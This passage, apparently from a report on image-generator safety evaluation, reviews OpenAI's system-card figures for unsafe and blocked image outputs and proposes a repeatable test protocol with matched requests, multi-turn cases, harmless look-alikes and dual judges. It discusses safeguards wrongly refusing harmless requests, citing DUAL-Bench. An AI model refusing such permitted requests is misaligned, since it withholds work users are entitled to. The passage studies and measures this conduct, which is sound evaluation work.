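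| Sunburst, sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sunburst, violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The rate of unsafe pictures is low for prompts designed to produce them, but neither version's improvement over Images 2.0 is statistically significant. Results for individual categories are even less certain. In the extremism category, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but one unsafe picture from 39 prompts would give a rate of 2.56%, so the whole improvement may be a single picture.

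A rough catch rate for Sunburst's filters is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and unsafe shares. It is about 99% for sexual content but only 78% for wrongdoing. This could be because nudity is visible in a picture, while the harm in a fake document depends on how someone plans to use it. Both figures may be too high, since some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

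OpenAI's rates are far below the 26.4% that Lee and colleagues found for GPT-5's text-to-image results in UniSAFE. The systems, prompts and definitions of harm all differ, so these results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's rates also depend on automated labels, which OpenAI says may contain errors. If the labelling model resembles the filter model, both may miss the same harmful pictures, and the true rates would then be higher than reported.

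The card includes no refusal rate for harmless requests and no separate result for multi-turn editing. OpenAI did measure needless refusals alongside unsafe output in its earlier addendum on GPT-4o's image generation (OpenAI, 2025).

One test in the card covers harmful knowledge conveyed through images. OpenAI took questions it uses to assess language models' biological and cyber capabilities, had the image models draw their reasoning and answers, and graded the final answer in each picture. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" capability level, but as a precaution OpenAI still applies its biological safety policy to all input and output images.

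Arab48 reports that OpenAI tested the safeguards of Images 2.6, released in November 2026, with 3,077 difficult requests. The safeguards failed to block unsafe output for 1.72% of them with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare. OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference when it compared the new versions with the old ones, so these rates may be higher than September's only because the new requests are harder.

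Google publishes less about image output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* lists the types of safety evaluation and refers readers to the base model's card, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. The safety table in that card covers text answers to text and images, several languages, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals, but not generated images. The *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* does describe human evaluations of image quality that use multi-turn and multi-image requests, so Google can already run the kind of test that a safety evaluation of image output needs.

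### An acceptance check

An operator should test the exact version and settings that users will get, with all filters on, and decide beforehand which error rates are acceptable. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026 and Images 2.6 in November, so the test also has to be practical to repeat every few months.

**Matched text and image requests** come first. The tester asks for the same forbidden content once as text and once as an image, in equally open or equally disguised wording, and records whether the system refused in words, returned an error or produced something. Sending each request several times helps, because services don't always respond the same way twice. If none of $n$ independent requests leads to a harmful picture, the true rate is still uncertain, with a 95% upper limit of about

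$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 requests without a single harmful picture.

The tester then runs **multi-turn cases**, including compositions of uploaded images, each paired with the equally difficult harmless control described earlier. The tester scores the picture after every turn and watches any animation in full. If users can choose how much the model plans, the tester should run the cases at the lowest and highest settings. OpenAI did something similar for an earlier model. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes tests in both a standard mode and a "thinking" mode.

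**Harmless look-alikes**, such as the dog on the rug, measure how much the safeguards interfere with harmless requests. The tester counts refusals and checks that the accepted pictures show what the user asked for. Some of the uploaded photographs should be noisy. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of text answers from vision-language models, found that small changes to an image could trigger unwarranted refusals, and that heavily safety-trained models could mistake background noise for a sign of harm. A safeguard fails the check if it passes the first two stages by refusing these harmless requests.

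Two judges then score every output. They should work differently so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes, and neither should be the model that filters images in the service. At least one should see the user's request. The tester reports each judge's rate separately, because an average would hide even a disagreement as large as the one over BAGEL's I2P pictures.

**A human sample** comes last, and its members should rate more than the pictures on which the judges disagree. Suppose both judges flag 60 of 1,000 pictures, they disagree on 140, and both pass the remaining 800. People rate all 200 pictures in the first two groups and a random 200 from the third. If they find 55, 50 and 4 harmful pictures respectively, the estimated total is

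$$55+50+800\times\frac{4}{200}=121,$$

or 12.1% of all the pictures. The judges' agreement alone would have suggested 6%, and counting every picture that either judge flagged would have suggested 20%. The third group adds the most uncertainty. Four harmful pictures in a sample of 200 are compatible with anything from about 6 to 40 among the full 800, so a tester who needs a more precise estimate should have people rate more of the pictures that both judges passed.
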